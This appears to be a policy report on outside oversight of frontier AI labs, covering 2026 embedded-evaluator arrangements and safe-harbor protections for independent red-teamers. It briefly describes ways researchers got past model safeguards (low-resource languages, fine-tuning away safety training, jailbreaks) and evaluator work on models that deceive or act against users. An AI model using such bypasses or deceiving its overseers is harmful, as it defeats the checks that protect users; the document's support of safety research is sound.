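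The study describes who audits in each industry without measuring how well they do it, so it can't show that public auditors would do better. Public bodies have also missed serious problems. Until 2019, the US standards agency NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of facial recognition, so for years it overlooked that these systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Outside researchers prompted the change. A public auditor needs expertise as well as independence, and much of the expertise on frontier models is now in the companies and a few nonprofits.

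### The conditions evaluators asked for in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

1. AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
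2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time and on limited grounds, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
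5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signers include Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on outside oversight; Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*; Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the black-box paper; and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a 2024 proposal to protect uninvited researchers. But the signers ask for less than Ho and his co-authors recommended in 2022, because a company could meet all five of the letter's conditions and still choose and pay its own evaluators.

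The main arrangements of 2026 leave companies with at least that much control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. According to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a critical newsletter article, METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models for research.

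According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies later made a joint pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the pledge leaves each company to choose its partner and negotiate payment, redactions and the right to end the work. The table compares the three arrangements with more specific terms.

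| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can redact or delay | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot (February–March) | METR ran the pilot, and the companies agreed to take part | METR takes no cash from AI companies | The companies could redact, and METR disclosed whether this mattered | The assessment lasted one month, and a repeat would need the companies' consent |
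| METR at Anthropic (October) | Anthropic | METR takes no cash but accepts free model use | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto publication | Anthropic |
| Four assessors at OpenAI (November) | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI supplies its computing power and workspace | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed terms, and further access needs OpenAI's agreement |

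### METR at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced it was giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

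The publication terms are fairly strong. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, quotes Anthropic as saying that it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges had attacked this comparison in September, when Amodei first proposed it. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR would have access only as long as Anthropic allowed it. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

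Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the foundation expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

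The funding link is indirect, and METR's conduct since then counts against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. In November it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, since METR can publish a disagreement about a threshold but can't make Anthropic act on it.

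Redactions are the other weakness. On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but the study discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, which covers much more than the categories it described in October. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could accelerate other AI developers.

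A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter dated December 4 but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. So even legislators can't check whether METR judged the evidence well.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Among other things, this would help outside scientists tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Loss-of-control risk has no settled methods of measurement, so outsiders can learn little about the quality of an evaluator's work from its conclusion alone. Anthropic's commercial reason for secrecy may be sincere, but a public regulator could read the unredacted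 report and check METR's reasoning while protecting the same secrets.

### Few experts with many ties

Much of what Gyges describes would apply to almost any qualified evaluator. People who can assess a frontier model have often worked at the companies, studied with their staff or taken money from the same donors. A strict rule against such ties might leave nobody to do the work, and cooling-off periods would also shrink the pool.

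Raji and colleagues would enlarge the pool of auditors by accrediting law firms, journalists and public-interest groups as well as academics. This suits audits for discrimination better than a search for deception in a model's training. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organizations form consortia or subcontract, so that none needs every skill. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to build expertise by carrying out audits themselves, which would take years but produce experts whom no AI company pays.

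Because auditors are scarce, it is reasonable to accept some who have social ties to a company's staff or used to work with them, provided they disclose this. But scarcity doesn't justify letting companies choose the auditor, control its funding or decide what the public may read, since a central fund could pay the same 35 people at METR and a regulator could assign them to a company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

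On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its earlier *Strengthening safety with external testing* described outside assessors as protection against "self-confirmation", the risk that a company's own tests will support what it already believes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

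The four organizations have different tasks. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed scope. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for its four-month pilot on models that act against users. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. In Raji's terms, it is internal oversight, even if the results are useful.

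Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the unredacted report.

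These are real safeguards, but the agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has argued that some of the worst risks may arise in such models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it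 can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. A company has reason to control who discusses its secrets, but managers who screened interviews were part of the problem in the PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. An employee with a serious concern may also not want OpenAI to know that they spoke to an assessor.

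Employees can tell outside researchers what they have missed, Von Arx told NPR. The AI Evaluator Forum's fourth condition would protect evaluators, but not the employees who talk to them, from retaliation.

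## Protecting researchers who test without an invitation

Embedded evaluators can negotiate protection from retaliation before they start, but researchers who test a released model on their own initiative have only the standard terms of service, which often forbid the testing. These researchers still provide external oversight in Raji's strict sense, because they work independently of the company.

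Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose that AI companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules.

### What the terms of service forbid

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not get a model to produce, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons. To find out whether a model will produce such things, a researcher has to ask for them. This breaks the usage policy and therefore the terms of service, which allow the company to close the researcher's account or sue.

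In tests of this kind, researchers found that they could get past GPT-4's refusals by writing in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove a model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service. Several of Longpre's coauthors took part in this work.

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. None of the companies fully protected good-faith research into everything its usage policy prohibited.

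| Company | Legal safe harbor | Discloses how it enforces its rules | Explains why it blocked a prompt | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety, with an unclear boundary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with Anthropic the sole judge of good faith | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, with Meta the sole judge of good faith | No | No | No |
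| Cohere | No formal one, but its policy allows adversarial testing if the tester reports harmful outputs immediately | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The authors withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but they describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a coauthor of the paper. Southen investigated what he and Gary Marcus called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

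The rest of the evidence about researchers comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They worry that researchers delay projects, study milder attacks than they otherwise would, and share sensitive findings only with close contacts. They admit that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who gave up on safety research or never had access. It can't be used to estimate how common these problems are, and it may well understate them, since the people the terms deterred most are missing.

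### The two promises

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to threaten or take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. The two most important US laws here are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The first allows civil suits against people who access a computer without the owner's authorization or beyond what the owner authorized. The second allows civil suits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. The company would declare the research authorized under the first law, give up its claims under the second, and waive any of its own terms that prohibit the testing. If someone else took the researcher to court, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

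Security researchers have faced legal threats under the first law, and the second hampered them enough that they sought an exemption. In the nearest example Longpre and colleagues give from generative AI, OpenAI tried to have *The New York Times*'s copyright suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself, not suing a safety researcher, so suspension is the better-documented danger.

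The technical safe harbor deals with account suspension. The company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith, and not to limit research because it may be against the company's interests. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell researchers from people who only claim to be.

One proposal is for trusted third parties to review researchers in advance. Universities, nonprofits or a public program such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource would decide which researchers get access, and would be responsible for any misuse under their credentials. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The other proposal is a transparent appeals process. The company would still decide who gets access, but it would publish its criteria, explain its decisions, and ideally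 let an independent reviewer hear challenges to a suspension.

### From proposal to publication

An appendix to the paper combines registration with appeals. Suppose a university researcher suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous chemistry advice to people who write in Zulu. Before testing, the researcher registers the project with the company, giving the team's names and affiliations, the account they will use, the timeline, and the prohibited topics they intend to raise.

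The company's filters then flag the prompts. The company could suspend the account if the researcher had not registered. Because the researcher has, staff first check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the prompts fit the registered plan, and whether there is any sign that the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If they find no problems, the technical safe harbor should keep the account open. A company that still has concerns can suspend it, but must explain why to the researcher's institution or supervisor. The researcher can appeal and should get a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The legal safe harbor has applied since the first prompt, because the company has waived the terms that prohibited the testing.

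If the chatbot does give the dangerous advice, the researcher promptly reports this to the company in private and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, while the company works on a fix. The researcher may then publish, unless releasing the details would break the law. Both promises still hold if the findings embarrass the company, but not if the researcher publishes before the period ends without the company's agreement.

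### Whether malicious users could claim protection

Longpre and colleagues say the safe harbor protects people based on their conduct, which others can judge afterwards, so someone who wants a recipe for a nerve agent couldn't get protection just by claiming to do research. Anyone who claims the protection has to show, in court if necessary, that they followed the rules, and a person who broke them or the law gets no protection. The company can't be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were in 2024, because it could then withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

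This answer works well for lawsuits, which always come after the event. It is less convincing for accounts, because a registered user with permission to ask about nerve agents might get the recipe before anyone reviews what they did with it. Registration and institutional responsibility reduce that risk but exclude some researchers. An independent artist such as Southen would need a recognized institution to sponsor the work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they have not engaged enough with counterarguments and that the trade-off needs empirical study.

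A company can also waive only its own claims, so it can't protect a researcher from criminal prosecution, which is a real possibility for anyone testing whether an image generator will produce illegal images. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. But that policy covers research on security flaws, so a researcher testing for bias or bad medical advice may not be able to rely on it. Longpre and colleagues think a guaranteed safe harbor from prosecution may require a statute.

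The proposal covers only systems that a company has released to the public. It doesn't give researchers white-box access or let them examine the models a company uses internally, so it can only supplement embedded evaluation.

### The copyright exemption

Government could have removed part of the legal risk without the companies' consent. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urged it to act, noting that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. By then the U.S. Copyright Office was considering an exemption from Section 1201 for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an advocacy group that supported the exemption, cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said legal risk was holding back independent work.

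The Librarian of Congress, acting on the Copyright Office's advice, refused the exemption in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends an exemption only if the preponderance of the evidence supports it. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that the office found too little evidence that Section 1201 had deterred researchers. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, attributed the harms to companies' control of their online platforms. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes another official as saying that the research fell outside Section 1201 and that the decision was no comment on its value. The NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, had supported the researchers.

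The refusal to grant an exemption hurt researchers less than it might seem, because the final rule clarifies that techniques used in trustworthiness research do not violate Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomes this clarification in *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. Perlmutter's reasoning also supports asking companies for promises, since a copyright exemption would not have stopped them from suspending researchers' accounts.

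### Where to send a flaw report

A safe harbor requires researchers to report flaws properly, but many do not know where to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, calls for legal protection, standardized flaw reports, and relays to pass those reports along the supply chain. It defines a flaw broadly as any condition or behavior that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

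Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system on that definition in *FLARE-AI*. They first surveyed 12 existing systems, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. They saw little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' systems too. A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats several companies' models therefore has to notify each company separately.

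FLARE-AI replaces these reports with one form with six required fields. Researchers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs them to the appropriate authorities and stops the submission, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, they can download the report or send it to the developers, security agencies and incident databases they choose. The designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The system can't force a company to fix a flaw or prevent it from closing the reporter's account.

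### What companies offer in 2026

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Partial protection was already fairly common, however. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. Of the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, 67% included some kind of safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of vendors whose policies did not mention them.

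But such a clause may not cover the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. Eleven vendors mentioned jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but only three accepted reports of them as eligible. Google excluded them on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. The first reason makes sense for ordinary security, where the victim is another customer, but little sense for biological weapons, where the danger comes from the user.

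OpenAI has publicly gone furthest in protecting these researchers. After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". In March 2026, it announced a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of serious safety and abuse risks even if they are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the program excludes jailbreaks that cause no clear harm, though OpenAI may make exceptions, and leaves biological risks to private campaigns. To join OpenAI's biology bounty, researchers must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI therefore chooses who can join the tests most relevant to the worst dangers, and it can restrict what they reveal. A company can also offer a bounty for certain reports without promising not to suspend the people who make them.

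Anthropic and Google also take reports from outsiders, on narrower terms. The FLARE-AI survey describes Anthropic's public form as a channel for security vulnerabilities and its model safety bounty as invite-only. Google's reward program accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines and directs complaints about content elsewhere. Neither the survey nor Piao and colleagues compared how companies handle suspensions and appeals, so these sources offer more evidence about what the companies will pay for than about how they treat researchers whose accounts they have flagged.

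Two newer frameworks address retaliation directly. One is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, published in January by HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies. It provides standard wording that a company can adopt to authorize AI testing and protect the testers. It helps only researchers who test a company that has adopted it. If the two sides disagree about good faith, HackerOne refers them to common best practices in security research. The company doesn't control those practices, but nobody is designated to decide whether the researcher followed them.

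The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, goes further by having companies that sign promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a released model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully access or use confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can delay publication for at most 30 business days, about half the usual 90-day wait, except in unusual cases such as a finding whose release would materially increase the risk.

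The same clause gives evaluators free access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which is more than Longpre and colleagues asked for. But the company chooses the evaluators from applicants, using criteria it writes and publishes. The clause doesn't cover researchers whom the company turns down or who never applied.
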